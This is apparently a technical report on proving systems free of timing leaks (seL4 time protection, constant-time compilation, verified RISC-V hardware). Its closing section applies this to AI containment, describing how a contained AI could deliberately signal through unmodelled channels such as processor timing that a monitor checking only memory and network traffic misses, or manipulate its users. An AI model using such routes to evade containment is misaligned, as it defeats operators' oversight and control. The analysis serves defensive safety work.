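Microreset made the core 0.4% larger. The slowest switch took 21,755 processor cycles, including 18,646 to write modified data back to memory, and the team set the padding to 22,000 cycles. At 1 GHz and 1,000 switches a second, the added overhead is about 2.1% of the processor's time.

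The figure of 22,000 cycles comes from measurements of a completely modified cache, plus a small margin. It is not a proved worst-case execution time (WCET), and seL4 currently has no valid one. If a rare combination of events made a switch take 23,000 cycles, B would start late, and the delay could depend on what A had done.

CVA6 executes instructions in order, which makes the reset fairly simple. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) adapted the method to OpenC910, a commercial RISC-V processor that executes instructions out of order. This processor keeps a table of where it stores each of the program's registers. The table affects timing, so the kernel should reset it, but then the processor could no longer find the registers' values. The kernel therefore saves the registers to memory before the reset and loads them again afterwards. The processor already had instructions for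 clearing its caches and branch predictors and needed only one new instruction for the rest. The protection slowed programs down by 1.0% on average, with a switch every 10 million cycles. Leaks through the two level 1 caches and a branch predictor fell below the noise limit.

### What the kernel needs to know about the hardware

Time protection requires a new hardware–software contract, but the contract does not have to say how fast each instruction is. It has to guarantee the following:

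- The kernel can divide or reset every piece of hardware state that depends on earlier activity and can affect timing.
- A reset always produces the same state, whatever happened before, and takes no longer than a known maximum.
- The kernel knows which memory addresses compete for the same places in the large caches.
- The kernel can wait until a fixed time.

Manufacturers could therefore still change their caches and branch predictors without breaking the contract.

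A RISC-V task group is considering whether to add *fence.t* to the ISA, according to Trustworthy Systems. The Munich company PlanV plans to verify the hardware that implements the instruction. Without such a proof, a theorem about the kernel has to assume that *fence.t* resets everything it should.

### A model with caches and a clock

Sison and colleagues published a machine-checked model in 2023 that, unlike the one behind the 2013 proof, contains caches and a clock, in a very simplified form:

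- Flushable state represents everything in the core that the kernel resets at a switch. The running domain can observe all of it.
- Partitionable state represents the large caches. Each domain can observe its own part, plus any part that the kernel's shared data affects.
- The clock is a number that only the running domain can read.

The model lets a running domain change the flushable state in almost any way, without describing how a cache or a branch predictor works. The proof therefore has to assume that domain A leaves its secrets there, and it shows that the switch removes them before domain B starts.

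The clock works in a similar way. Let T₀ be the time when the timer interrupt is due, and let w₀ be the longest that handling another interrupt can delay it. The kernel then flushes its shared data from the large caches, flushes the on-core state and changes the current domain, which take at most w₁, w₂ and w₃. It pads the switch until

T₀ + w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + w₃.

Suppose the interrupt is due at 10,000 microseconds and the four limits are 5, 10, 30 and 5 microseconds. B then always starts at 10,050, whether the on-core flush took 12 microseconds or 28. Before the padding, the clock's value may depend on A, but afterwards it is the same in every run. The proof needs only these upper limits, not the actual durations.

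The model also required a more precise form of noninterference. Under the 2013 definition, if the policy lets A send information to B, then anything A can observe may flow to B. Once the model includes caches, that would permit timing leaks from A to B. The new definition lets the policy specify which parts of memory and which system calls A may use to send information.

Sison and colleagues give the example of a web browser that handles passwords and is allowed to communicate with the network only through a trusted program that encrypts its data. The kernel must stop the browser from using timing to signal directly to the network software. It must also stop hidden signals from the browser to the encryption program, which might otherwise pass them on by accident.

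The main theorem is that, for every domain u, if two states look the same to u, have the same schedule, and agree on whatever the current domain may send to u, then they still look the same to u after the next step that u can observe. The model and proofs take up about 7,900 lines in Isabelle/HOL.

This theorem is about a generic operating system that meets a list of requirements. It shows that a kernel with time protection can be free of these leaks, but someone still has to prove that seL4 meets the requirements.

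### Memory accesses that nobody can predict

Each time the kernel reads or writes memory, it may change what is in the caches, so a proof about seL4 seems to need a trace, the exact sequence of addresses that the kernel accesses. Nobody can know this sequence in advance, because the compiler may rearrange the accesses and an out-of-order processor may rearrange them again. The caches also follow undocumented rules about which data to replace.

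The 2013 solution of making every visible result deterministic does not work for timing channels, because manufacturers do not publish the necessary information. Even if they did, the model would be far too complicated for a proof.

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) replaces the exact trace with a touched-address set, which contains every address the kernel might access. The set can also include addresses the kernel doesn't access, such as the rest of a thread record when the kernel reads only one field.

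Suppose B's memory consists of addresses 1 to 4 and A's of addresses 5 to 8. B makes a system call whose touched-address set is {1, 2}. The kernel might read 1 and then write 2, or read 2 three times, or do nothing. The proof covers all these sequences, and none of them can affect A's part of the caches. If the set also contained 6, some sequences would leave a trace of B's activity in A's part, and the proof would fail.

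This leads to a simple condition called the partition subset invariant. Let TA be the touched-address set, let φ translate its virtual addresses into physical ones, and let P(d) be the physical addresses that belong to the running domain d. The invariant is

φ(TA) ⊆ P(d).

In words, the kernel touches only the running domain's memory. The few pieces of data that all domains' kernels share need separate treatment.

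Even if B accesses only its own memory, the order of those accesses could depend on A's secret. The model therefore assumes that the hardware's choice among the possible traces depends only on microarchitectural state that the running domain can observe. This is reasonable if the hardware keeps the partitions apart, but it would be false on a processor with a hidden component that no flush can clear, such as a prefetcher that remembers A's accesses, like the one suspected in the Intel tests.

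### The conditional theorem

Let K be a model of the kernel that records touched addresses, and let Kμ be the same model with flushable state, partitionable state and a clock added. The main theorem of Buckley and colleagues has the form

C(K) and I(K) and D(K) ⟹ Cμ(Kμ).

Its parts have the following meanings:

- C(K) is the 2013 confidentiality property with one addition: if two runs look the same to the running domain, their touched-address sets must also be the same.
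- I(K) says that every ordinary step obeys the partition subset invariant.
- D(K) says that every domain switch flushes and pads correctly.
- Cμ(Kμ) is confidentiality for the extended model. It also requires the clock and all the microarchitectural state that the running domain can observe to be the same in both runs.

The model leaves out B's measurements. They are unnecessary because if nothing B can observe depends on A's secret, no measurement by B can reveal the secret.

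The team proved the implication in Isabelle/HOL. They did not prove C(K) and I(K) for seL4, so the theorem does not yet show that seL4 is free of timing channels.

The approach should fit well with refinement. A proof that covers every trace within a set also covers the trace an implementation produces, provided the implementation never touches an address outside the set. Someone still has to prove that the C code meets this condition, and the code accesses some addresses that do not appear in the abstract specification.

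### Changes to the kernel

The formal work exposed a flaw in the original design. In step 4 of the switch, the kernel read its shared data so that it would always be in the cache. Buckley and colleagues realised that this does not put the cache into a known state, because whether reading one item pushes out another depends on the cache's replacement rules and its current contents. They concluded that no series of ordinary reads and writes can guarantee a particular state without a reliable description of those rules.

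An instruction that flushes chosen addresses from the large caches would solve this problem. For now, the team found that it can be avoided by running the domains in a fixed order, because their kernels then need to share almost nothing except a link to the next domain. The kernel reads this link only during a switch and always in the same way, so it reveals nothing secret.

Other changes simplified the kernel. Ge and colleagues had let the first program create the kernel copies while the system was running, but the new version creates them at startup from a fixed configuration. The kernel also no longer copies its stack at each switch, because the stack's contents are always the same at that point.

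To check that fixed copies still worked, the team repeated the test for leaks through the kernel's code. A either made a particular system call or did nothing, and B timed the same call. When A and B shared one kernel image, the test measured a leak of 9.6 millibits, well above the noise limit of 0.1. With separate images, it measured 0.1 millibits, equal to the noise limit. The test used 100,000 samples on a CVA6 processor with *fence.t*. The result agrees with the model's prediction, but the test covers only one way of leaking information.

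### The state of the proof in September 2026

Trustworthy Systems then put the project on hold when its Australian funding ran out, and restarted it after the German Cyberagentur announced new funding in January 2025. In April 2024, Heiser wrote on the seL4 mailing list that time protection was experimental and not part of the mainline kernel.

The first plan for the proof also ran into a problem. Many existing seL4 proofs rely on an operation only reading memory and therefore changing nothing, but if the specification records touched addresses, even a read changes the record. Buckley and colleagues had expected this and built tools to adapt the proofs by showing that an operation changes nothing except the touched-address set.

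In *Where are we with Time Protection?*, a talk at the seL4 Summit in September 2026, Sison reported that the plan still broke more than 685 proofs, not counting those the team had already repaired. About 245 concerned the kernel's basic invariants, 94 its access control and 346 its information flow. The team expected more proofs to break in the layers below the abstract specification.

The new plan uses a touched-address set that never changes. Its main condition, the TA invariant, is that the references stored in kernel objects do not point outside this set. The kernel finds its objects by following such references, so it should never reach an address outside the set. The specification no longer has to record every access, and the existing proofs that an operation changes nothing remain valid. In the C code, the proof will have to show that each memory access passes a check against the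 set. Sai Nair and Thomas Liang developed parts of this approach in their 2025 UNSW theses.

The team has connected seL4's abstract specification to the 2023 time-protection proofs, except for the TA invariant, whose proof Sison listed as in progress. The refinement proofs and the proof for the C code are also unfinished. All of this work is for 64-bit RISC-V and a policy of total isolation, under which no domain may send anything to another.

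### One-way communication

Total isolation is too strict for many systems. A common requirement is a data diode, which lets information flow in only one direction. For instance, B might collect public data and pass it to A, which combines it with secrets, but no information may flow back to B.

The obvious way to let B send data to A is a page of memory that B can write and A can only read, but this can also leak information from A to B. When A reads the page, it can push other data out of the part of the cache that they share. B's next accesses may then be slower, which lets B learn that A has read the page. A policy that considers only the contents of memory would not detect this, because A never writes anything.

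Notifications have a similar problem. When B notifies A, the kernel updates A's records. How long this takes depends on which of A's data is in the cache, and B can measure the delay. Padding the call to a fixed duration would not be enough. The kernel may touch different addresses depending on whether A is waiting, which leaves traces in the on-core caches while B is still running. Buckley and colleagues expect that these notifications will need a separate system call so that ordinary ones stay fast.

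In a 2025 thesis, Varun Sethu tested three ways to share memory using only cache colouring. Sison summarised the results:

- The kernel can copy each page from B's memory to A's during the domain switch. This closed the channel, but the overhead was about 19–34% per page.
- The system can reserve some colours for shared pages. This wastes cache space, because a typical Arm board has only 16 colours, and the kernel still has to flush the reserved part at each switch.
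- The kernel can try to flush the shared part by reading other data into it. This still leaked if the shared memory was too large, because the cache chose what to replace in a way that looked random. Proving that it works would also require the cache's replacement rules.

The team has therefore turned to new hardware, a RISC-V platform called Cheshire that is based on CVA6. The kernel can divide Cheshire's last-level cache into partitions of different sizes and flush them one at a time. It could then let A and B share a partition and flush it at each switch, without copying any pages. In September 2026 the team was still adding padding to this flush, since its duration could also leak information. The proof for one-way communication will come later and use the more precise policies from the 2023 model.

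### What a finished proof would leave out

Buckley and colleagues assume a single core that runs one thread at a time. This avoids a problem that flushing cannot solve. If A and B run on different cores at the same time, they compete for the connection to main memory, so A can slow B down by using it heavily, and the kernel has no opportunity to reset it. Ge and colleagues avoided the problem by letting only one domain run at a time when strict confinement was necessary, even if the processor had several cores. The verification of seL4 for several cores is unfinished.

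The model also leaves out memory-controller state and physical channels such as power consumption, temperature, sound and electromagnetic radiation. Attackers usually need to be near the machine to use the physical channels, so the team treats those as a separate problem.

Time protection also cannot hide delays in a program's own permitted messages. If A is a password checker that stops at the first wrong character, B still learns something about the password from how long each answer takes, even if the kernel flushes and pads perfectly. The kernel cannot identify which delays in A's code depend on a secret, so A's programmers have to remove those delays.

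## Can hardware and cryptographic code be proved free of timing leaks?

Even with time protection, programmers must remove secret-dependent delays from their own code. Cryptographers do this with constant-time programming, which keeps secrets away from anything that affects speed. Researchers have proved that some programs are constant-time, that a compiler preserves this property, and that a small processor adds no timing leaks of its own. The processors in these proofs are much simpler than commercial ones, and each proof depends on a model of what an attacker can observe.

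### Constant-time code and the leakage trace

In constant-time code, secrets must not affect which branches the program takes or which memory addresses it accesses. Secrets also must not be operands of instructions whose running time depends on their operands, which is often true of division. A constant-time program may still take longer on a longer message if the message's length is public.

A constant-time password checker compares all the characters, combines the differences and checks the result only at the end. Suppose a three-character password is stored at addresses 100 to 102 and the guess at 200 to 202. The checker reads 100 and 200, then 101 and 201, then 102 and 202, whatever the characters are. A version that stops at the first mismatch reads only 100 and 200 if the first characters differ.

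Proofs describe this behaviour with a leakage trace, a list of the addresses a program reads or writes and the branches it takes. The trace does not include the contents of memory. Let L(p, s) be the trace for public inputs p and secret inputs s. The program is constant-time if there is a function f such that, for all p and s,

L(p, s) = f(p).

This is noninterference with the trace as an extra output. We have to choose f before we know the secret, because every program would pass if we could choose a different f for each secret. For the password checker, f needs only the two starting addresses and the length. If the program later branches on whether the password was correct, f also needs that bit, so the specification has to declare it public.

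### How compilers break and preserve the property

A compiler can turn constant-time source code into machine code that leaks. Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025), in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, give two examples. Kyber and HQC, two encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers, divide secret numbers by a constant. At low optimisation settings, compilers used a division instruction whose duration depended on the secret, which attackers could exploit. At high optimisation settings, a compiler may replace a loop that compares every character with one that stops early. In both cases the program still computes the right result, so an ordinary proof of compiler correctness allows the change.

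Conoly and colleagues proved that the compiler for Bedrock2, a C-like language, preserves constant time down to RISC-V machine code. For each stage of the compiler, they showed how to calculate the new program's trace from the old one's, so if the source program's trace doesn't depend on secrets, the machine code's trace doesn't either. For example, when the compiler moves a variable from a register to the stack, the program has to read and write additional addresses, but these depend only on the stack's location and the branches taken so far.

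The compiler also chooses where on the stack to put each buffer, and the source language does not specify the location. Under ordinary refinement, the compiler could generate code that picks an address based on a secret. The team therefore required each address to be a function of the trace so far. Their first version of this rule was wrong because it did not record the chosen address in the trace, so two buffers allocated in a row had to have the same address.

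One of their test programs reads a password until the user presses Enter. It has to compare every secret character with the newline character and branch on the result, but they proved that the trace reveals only the password's length. The compiler must preserve this property. If it replaced the comparison with a table of 256 jump targets, one for each possible character, the program would still work but would leak the whole password.

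The compiler already preserved constant time, so the team only had to prove that it did. One person adapted the proofs in 38 weeks, working 18 hours a week. This added about 1,350 lines to some 11,200 lines of existing proof, plus about 1,000 lines of functions for calculating traces. Others had earlier adapted 17 of CompCert's 20 stages, but only for languages without nondeterminism. The Bedrock2 theorem covers only programs that finish, and it does not establish whether a real processor's timing depends only on the trace.

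### Spectre and leakage contracts

The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, disclosed in 2018, showed that timing on most fast processors depends on more than the trace. This class of attack affected nearly every high-performance processor shipped since the mid-1990s, according to Lau's MIT thesis, *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts* (2026). To save time, a processor guesses which way a branch will go and starts on the instructions that follow. If the guess is wrong, it discards their results, but the data they loaded may stay in the cache.

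Suppose a program checks that a position is inside an array before reading it. The processor may wrongly predict that the check will succeed, read a secret beyond the end of the array and use it to choose another address to load. The processor then restores its registers, but the second load has changed the cache, which can affect later timing. According to the ISA, the program never performed either load, so neither is in its leakage trace. The program can therefore leak the secret even when a proof that it is constant-time by the ISA is correct.

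A leakage contract between hardware and software lists everything that may affect timing. *Citadel* (Drean, Gomez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) divides it into a leakage model, which defines what each instruction reveals, and an execution model, which defines which wrongly guessed instructions count. If these instructions count, programmers have to keep secrets out of code that never runs according to the ISA. Otherwise, the hardware must prevent these instructions from revealing anything.

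Lau's thesis presents a method called Granite for proving that a processor satisfies a contract in which wrongly guessed instructions do not count. Let W(p, s) be the signals an attacker can observe on the processor's external wires in every clock cycle. The processor must satisfy the following condition for all public inputs p:

(L(p, s) = L(p, s′) for all s, s′) ⟹ (W(p, s) = W(p, s′) for all s, s′).

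If the trace defined by the contract does not depend on secrets, then nothing the attacker can observe depends on them either, even at the level of individual clock cycles.

### A multiplier that is faster for zero

Lau explains the method with a multiplier that takes one cycle if either operand is zero and n cycles otherwise. If n is 8, then 0 × 57 takes one cycle, while 6 × 7 and 9 × 9 each take eight. This shortcut is useful, but its timing reveals whether an operand is zero. The specification has to allow this leak and no other, without fixing the number of cycles.

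It does so by reducing each request to one bit, which is 1 if either operand is zero. When a result is ready must depend only on these bits and on when the requests arrived. The specification also requires the results to be correct and in the right order.

One can prove that such a function exists with a second copy of the multiplier, called a shadow copy, which receives only the bits. It multiplies zero by zero if the bit is 1, and two numbers whose binary digits are all ones if the bit is 0. When the real multiplier calculates 6 × 7, the shadow copy multiplies the two all-ones numbers, and both take eight cycles. The proof has to show that the two copies always finish at the same time. Since the shadow copy never receives the operands, the timing can then reveal nothing about them except the bit.

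If an engineer adds another shortcut for multiplying by 1, the real multiplier needs one cycle for 1 × 57, but the shadow copy still needs eight, so the proof fails. If the engineer instead cuts all slow multiplications to four cycles, both copies speed up equally and the specification doesn't have to change.

### A processor and a program in one theorem

*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) applies the method to a RISC-V processor that works on several instructions at once in a four-stage pipeline, predicts branches and handles interrupts. Here the shadow copy is a whole processor that runs the same program with dummy data in memory. Once the real processor is certain to complete an instruction, the shadow processor receives what the contract allows to leak, such as the direction of a branch, the address of a load or the multiplier's zero bit.

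This rules out leaks like Spectre. If the real processor wrongly guessed a branch and loaded from an address that depended on a secret, the shadow processor would not receive that address. If the load affected the timing of any visible signal, the two processors would differ and the proof would fail.

Interrupts need an extra rule because the processor may finish some instructions before it handles an interrupt. Ordinary refinement would let the processor respond at once if a secret bit is 1 and later if the bit is 0. Granite requires that when the processor responds depend only on public information.

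The proof also exposed an error in the contract. When an interrupt arrives, the processor jumps to an address stored in a special register. The value a program writes to this register can therefore affect timing, but the first version of the contract did not list such writes as leaks. The team could not complete the proof until it added them. Lau notes that Conoly and colleagues' model of RISC-V also omitted this leak, because it is not apparent at the level of the ISA.

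The last step connects the processor to a program. The team wrote a tool that marks every byte and register as public or secret and follows the program to check whether a secret could enter the trace. They proved that any program the tool accepts is constant-time under the contract. This took about two days. They then used a standard compiler on an existing C version of Salsa20, an encryption algorithm, and the tool accepted the compiled code in less than a second.

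The result is a single theorem that, for this program on this processor, what an attacker can observe in each cycle is the same for all keys and messages. Anyone relying on the theorem doesn't have to trust the compiler, because the tool analyses the compiled program, or the contract, because it is only a step between the two proofs. They do have to trust the proof checker Rocq (formerly Coq), the models of memory and the outside world, and a 200-line program that translates the design into a standard hardware language.

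Salsa20 is an easy case because it uses no multiplication. The tool rejects any program that multiplies secret numbers, since the multiplier's timing might reveal that one of them is zero. Many public-key methods multiply secret numbers, so they would need a multiplier with a fixed duration and a contract that specifies it.

Adding the branch predictor to the processor took less than a day and left the specification unchanged, but adding interrupts required changes to both the specification and the proof. The team also verified a simpler three-stage processor against essentially the same specification, but the main proof was very different.

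The design supports only part of the RISC-V instruction set and runs one thread, and programs cannot modify their own code. The proof assumes that the memory's response time depends on addresses and not on the stored data. Standard tools can convert the design into a configuration for a programmable chip, but the team has not tested it on one as part of a complete system. The theorem doesn't require the processor to make progress, so a processor that does nothing would satisfy it.

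### Two domains on one chip

Granite covers a program that has the processor to itself. Lau's other method, MTIsolation, is for security domains that share a chip. In *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves*, Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues (2024) define domains on the same chip as isolated when they behave as though each had its own machine, connected to the others only through permitted channels. When a core switches domains, it must also behave as though the old machine had been replaced by a new one, keeping only what the specification lists.

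This specification does not mention caches or branch predictors, because separate machines share neither. It therefore also rules out leaks through components that nobody has thought to check. It doesn't restrict what the separate machines compute, so the proof can largely ignore whether the processor is correct, and a chip that added numbers wrongly could still pass.

The team proved this property for a design with two RISC-V cores. Each domain has its own region of memory, and a hardware monitor blocks access to the others. The cores take turns using main memory on a fixed schedule, so a core's turn goes unused if it has nothing to request. Before switching domains, the hardware clears the old domain's traces from state outside the ISA, such as caches and branch predictors. It keeps the register contents so that one domain can pass values to the next, which means programmers have to remove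 any secrets from the registers first. The proof covers domains that run at the same time on different cores, a case that the unfinished seL4 proof of time protection leaves out. But it applies only to this design, whereas seL4 has to run on existing processors.

| Version of the design | Lines of hardware code | Lines of proof | Total time for automated checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cores | 2,410 | 13,050 | 200 seconds |
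| With better branch prediction | 2,750 | 13,050 | 340 seconds |
| With caches | 2,850 | 17,750 | 380 seconds |

The specification has 280 lines. Improving the branch prediction took about a day and required no new proof by hand. Adding caches took three to four weeks, but the proofs for the cores and the monitor stayed the same.

Lau also describes an optimisation that would break isolation. Clearing a cache one line at a time is slow, so the hardware could instead label each line with the number of the current turn and ignore lines with older numbers. A switch would then only have to increase the number by 1. But the counter has a fixed size and eventually wraps round to 0, much as the one in hpke-rs did, and old lines would then count as valid again. Ordinary tests might never run long enough to reach this point, but the proof would fail. The hardware could avoid the problem by clearing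 the whole cache before the counter wraps round. The occasional delay would then reveal something about the number of switches, so the specification would have to permit that leak.

The theorem lets outsiders learn how long a domain runs and which domains are running. The time needed to clear a core can depend on what the previous domain did, so isolation and constant-time code are not enough to keep a secret. Lau suggests padding this step to a fixed duration, as time protection does, but warns that the overhead may be too high. A domain can also keep its core forever, because the design has no timer to force a switch. Lau calls combining MTIsolation with Granite a natural next step, but nobody has done it yet.

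### Small devices and commercial processors

Parfait, a 2024 framework by Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, avoids some of these difficulties by verifying one program on one processor. It is for hardware security modules, small devices that store keys and perform a few operations with them, such as signing a document. The application's specification defines the answer to each request, and the proof shows that the signals on the device's wires, including their timing, reveal nothing more than those answers.

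Parfait's tools can follow a program through millions of cycles because the program is fixed, so they don't have to consider other programs the processor might run. According to Lau, this works on simple processors such as PicoRV32. But each new program needs a new proof, whereas Granite's processor theorem covers all programs and only has to be combined with a check of the software.

Lau describes the verified processors as embedded-class, the kind found in small devices. Commercial processors for phones and servers are far larger. They can have hundreds of instructions in progress at once and execute them out of order, and they have prefetchers and several levels of cache. Extending MTIsolation to an out-of-order processor would mainly require a new proof that clearing the core works. Granite would need a full proof that the processor is functionally correct, including the exact point at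 which each instruction is certain to complete. That point is harder to define when the relevant information is spread across many components.

Citadel, a prototype by Drean and colleagues, is closer to a commercial design. It has two out-of-order cores on a programmable chip and can run Linux. It protects isolated programs from attacks like Spectre while slowing them by less than 5%. However, the case for its security is a written argument about contracts, not a machine-checked proof of the circuit.

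Drean and colleagues also doubt that constant-time programming will become common outside cryptography, and they expect nobody to rewrite operating systems or Python libraries this way. Citadel therefore lets a program's total running time depend on secrets. They justify this partly by arguing that such leaks are slow, citing a network attack that extracted only 15 bits an hour. At that rate a 128-bit key would take about eight and a half hours, so the argument is weak for a small secret that stays the same for months. For constant-time programs, Citadel can switch speculation off completely, but this increased the running time of a cryptographic library by 882%.

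### When the contract leaves out a real effect

Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala write that for constant-time programs their result "conclusively rules out information leakage through known and unknown timing side channels". This is true of time measured in clock cycles, but an attacker can also measure seconds. In 2022 researchers disclosed Hertzbleed, an attack on the many modern processors that lower their clock frequency when they use too much power. A processor's power use depends partly on the data it is processing, so two runs of a constant-time program can take the same number of cycles but a different number of seconds. For example, three billion cycles take 1 second at 3 GHz and about 1.03 seconds at 2.9 GHz. The researchers used this effect to recover keys from constant-time code.

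A theorem like Granite's would still hold for such a processor, because the theorem compares the two runs cycle by cycle. Lau's thesis excludes power use and timing within a cycle.

Lau responds to incomplete models by making the contract explicit, so that people can check and revise it. There is good evidence that this helps. HACL\*, for instance, assumes that multiplication takes a fixed time, which is false on some older Intel-compatible processors and some Arm ones. An engineer who reads this assumption can look up the processor, and a proof about the processor's circuit would reveal the conflict. The missing rule about interrupt registers was found this way. But a proof can find such an omission only if the model of the circuit includes the effect. Granite's model has no voltage, temperature or variable clock frequency, so no failed proof would have led anyone to Hertzbleed, which had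 to be found by measuring a real processor.

Revising the contract afterwards can also be difficult. Lau suggests estimating power use by counting how many of the processor's stored bits are 1 in each cycle, then proving that this count does not depend on secrets. By this measure, a register holding 0011 uses less power than one holding 0111, so loading a key could violate the contract. Lau acknowledges that most designs would fail and would probably have to change.

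Running the processor at a fixed frequency is simpler. Two runs with the same number of cycles then take the same time, so the existing theorem applies to seconds as well as cycles. The frequency has to be low enough that the processor never has to slow down, which reduces performance. The guarantee also depends on a setting that the proof doesn't cover and the operator has to check.

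## What do these omissions mean for a guarantee that an AI system is contained?

An AI system is contained if it can affect the outside world only through channels its operators have approved. A proof of containment would depend on conditions like the fixed clock frequency above. Any such guarantee consists of two claims. The first is that the property holds in the model, and the second is that the real system does nothing relevant that the model leaves out. A proof checker can confirm the first, but people have to establish the second by measurement, inspection and testing.

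### The theorem and the assumption

Let S be the set of acceptable behaviours, M the set of behaviours the model allows, and R the set of behaviours the real system can produce. The argument is then

(M ⊆ S and R ⊆ M) ⟹ R ⊆ S.

The proof establishes that every behaviour in the model meets the specification (M ⊆ S), but it is an assumption that the model includes every behaviour of the real machine (R ⊆ M). Suppose S forbids an AI system from changing another program's memory, and only the processor can write to memory in the model. If the real machine has a network card that writes to memory directly, R contains behaviours that are not in M. The other program's memory may still be safe, but the theorem no longer gives any reason to think so.

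Refinement alone does not preserve secrecy. We must also assume that the real system's choices among the permitted behaviours do not depend on the secret. Buckley and colleagues explicitly assumed this about hardware in their work on time protection.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The best-known proposal for proofs about AI systems states this condition in its definition. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components:

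- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or gives an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

The definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification. Where feasible, the model should also overapproximate them, allowing more than the real system will do. For example, if a disk write usually takes 2 to 5 milliseconds, the model might allow anything from 0 to 50. This makes R ⊆ M more likely. The seL4 proofs also overapproximate, by allowing user programs to change any memory they can reach. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way too, by allowing a set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting one.

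If an overapproximation allows too much, nothing useful can be proved from it. The CCAC team found this when every possible algorithm failed under its first network models. Overapproximation also works only for quantities that are in the model, so a model that leaves out the processor's clock frequency cannot account for changes in it.

World models can also include an estimate of their own unreliability. In a simple example from the paper, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps. The real system then meets the specification with probability at least

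(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a step lasts one second and ε is one in a million, this comes to about 92% for a day but only 7% for 30 days. The value of ε is itself an unproved estimate. It may also be too low for a capable AI system, which could seek out the situations where the model is wrong instead of meeting them by chance. Dalrymple and colleagues argue similarly against relying on tests, because an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

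They therefore recommend monitoring the system while it runs and disabling it if the world model appears inaccurate. Operators can usually stop a contained AI system without much harm, whereas a self-driving car cannot simply switch off its controller and needs a trustworthy backup. Operators could also approve the system for a limited period and then require a new verification. But monitoring helps only with effects that somebody measures. A monitor that checks only memory and network traffic would not detect a signal in the processor's timing.

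### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Containment can mean that an AI system cannot alter anything outside (integrity), cannot pass information out except through approved channels (confidentiality), or cannot exhaust or stall its host (availability). These claims need different proofs, and different omissions threaten them.

| Claim | What researchers have proved | Omitted behaviour that could make the claim false |
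|---|---|---|
| Integrity | On seL4, programs cannot change data without authority | Devices that write to memory directly, hardware faults, errors in boot code, unknown network connections |
| Confidentiality | The seL4 kernel has no storage channels between domains | Differences in timing, hidden processor state, power use |
| Availability | Some programs stay within stack and heap bounds, and a version of seL4 enforces processor budgets correctly | Kernel operations of unknown length, memory that runs out after a successful request, lasting overload |

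The evidence is strongest for guarantees of integrity, and leaving time out of the model does little to weaken them. The main danger is hardware that does not behave as documented. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

Confidentiality is much harder, partly because operators can't rely on the AI system to cooperate. Constant-time programming protects a secret only if the programmers want to protect it. If an AI system might signal on purpose, its operators have to treat it like the untrusted service in Lampson's confinement problem. Proofs that a given program is constant-time, such as Granite's for Salsa20, are then of little use. The relevant proofs show that the underlying system isolates any program, whatever the program does. Examples are MTIsolation's proof for a small two-core chip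 and the unfinished proof for time protection in seL4.

The time-protection proof also starts with total isolation. An AI system with no output is useless, so a practical policy has to permit some. The theorem can then establish only that no information gets out by other routes, not that the permitted answers are safe to read or act on. In guaranteed safe AI, the verifier has to approve every output before it takes effect. The safety of those outputs is a separate claim, with its own specification and world model.

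Availability matters because operators may need to stop the system quickly. Suppose a control program on the same computer must halt the AI system within 100 milliseconds. Proving that it can requires a worst-case execution time for the control program and for every kernel operation that might delay it, and the seL4 kernel still lacks one. Fixed quotas for memory and disk space and a fixed budget of processor time make the problem easier, because the control program then doesn't depend on what the AI system leaves over. A separate device that cuts the power doesn't depend on kernel timing.

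### Objections and simpler designs

Proposals for AI containment have long drawn on earlier work on confinement. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), by James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy, cites the confinement problem and explains how to build containers for studying AI systems. The containers should protect against information leaks, attacks from inside, and social engineering, in which the AI system manipulates its users. No model of a kernel includes those users, so even a complete proof about the kernel would cover only part of the protection the guidelines recommend.

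Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that people expect too much from such proofs. A proof is about symbols, and a strong guarantee about the physical world would need far better models and measurements than anyone is likely to have soon. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this, writing in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic, for instance, also depends on facts about human cells that physics does not supply.

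They have three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model:

- The model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee.
- Many of the worst scenarios involve an AI system that carries out complicated plans reliably. If such planning is possible, sufficiently accurate world models should be possible too.
- Every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

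The second answer is weak for containment. An AI system trying to send a signal would need to know about only one effect that the model leaves out, so its operators need to know about all of them. The third answer is right and describes a real advantage of formal methods, but a model makes explicit only the assumptions that the modelers knew they were making, as Hertzbleed showed.

Dickson's objection also matters less for some claims than for others. The claim that a system cannot write to a particular disk requires a model of one computer, which engineers designed and can partly inspect, while the claim that it will never harm anyone requires a model of people and societies. The prefetcher that spoiled the Intel results for time protection shows that even a computer can contain undocumented surprises, but far fewer than biology or politics.

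Simple hardware could reduce these omissions further. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to start with small sensors, memory devices and processors with proofs based on physics, and to build larger systems from them. Each part would also have to reveal failure or tampering. Early uses could be AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time, or that operators can switch off remotely. Such devices need much shorter specifications than a general-purpose AI system.

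Dedicated hardware helps even without a proof. An AI system with its own computer shares no cache or processor time with other programs, which removes most of the channels that time protection is meant to close. Amazon's rule against sharing processor cores follows the same reasoning. Information can still leak through whatever connects the computer to the outside, including its network cable and power supply. Dedicated hardware also means paying for a machine that does nothing when the AI system is idle.

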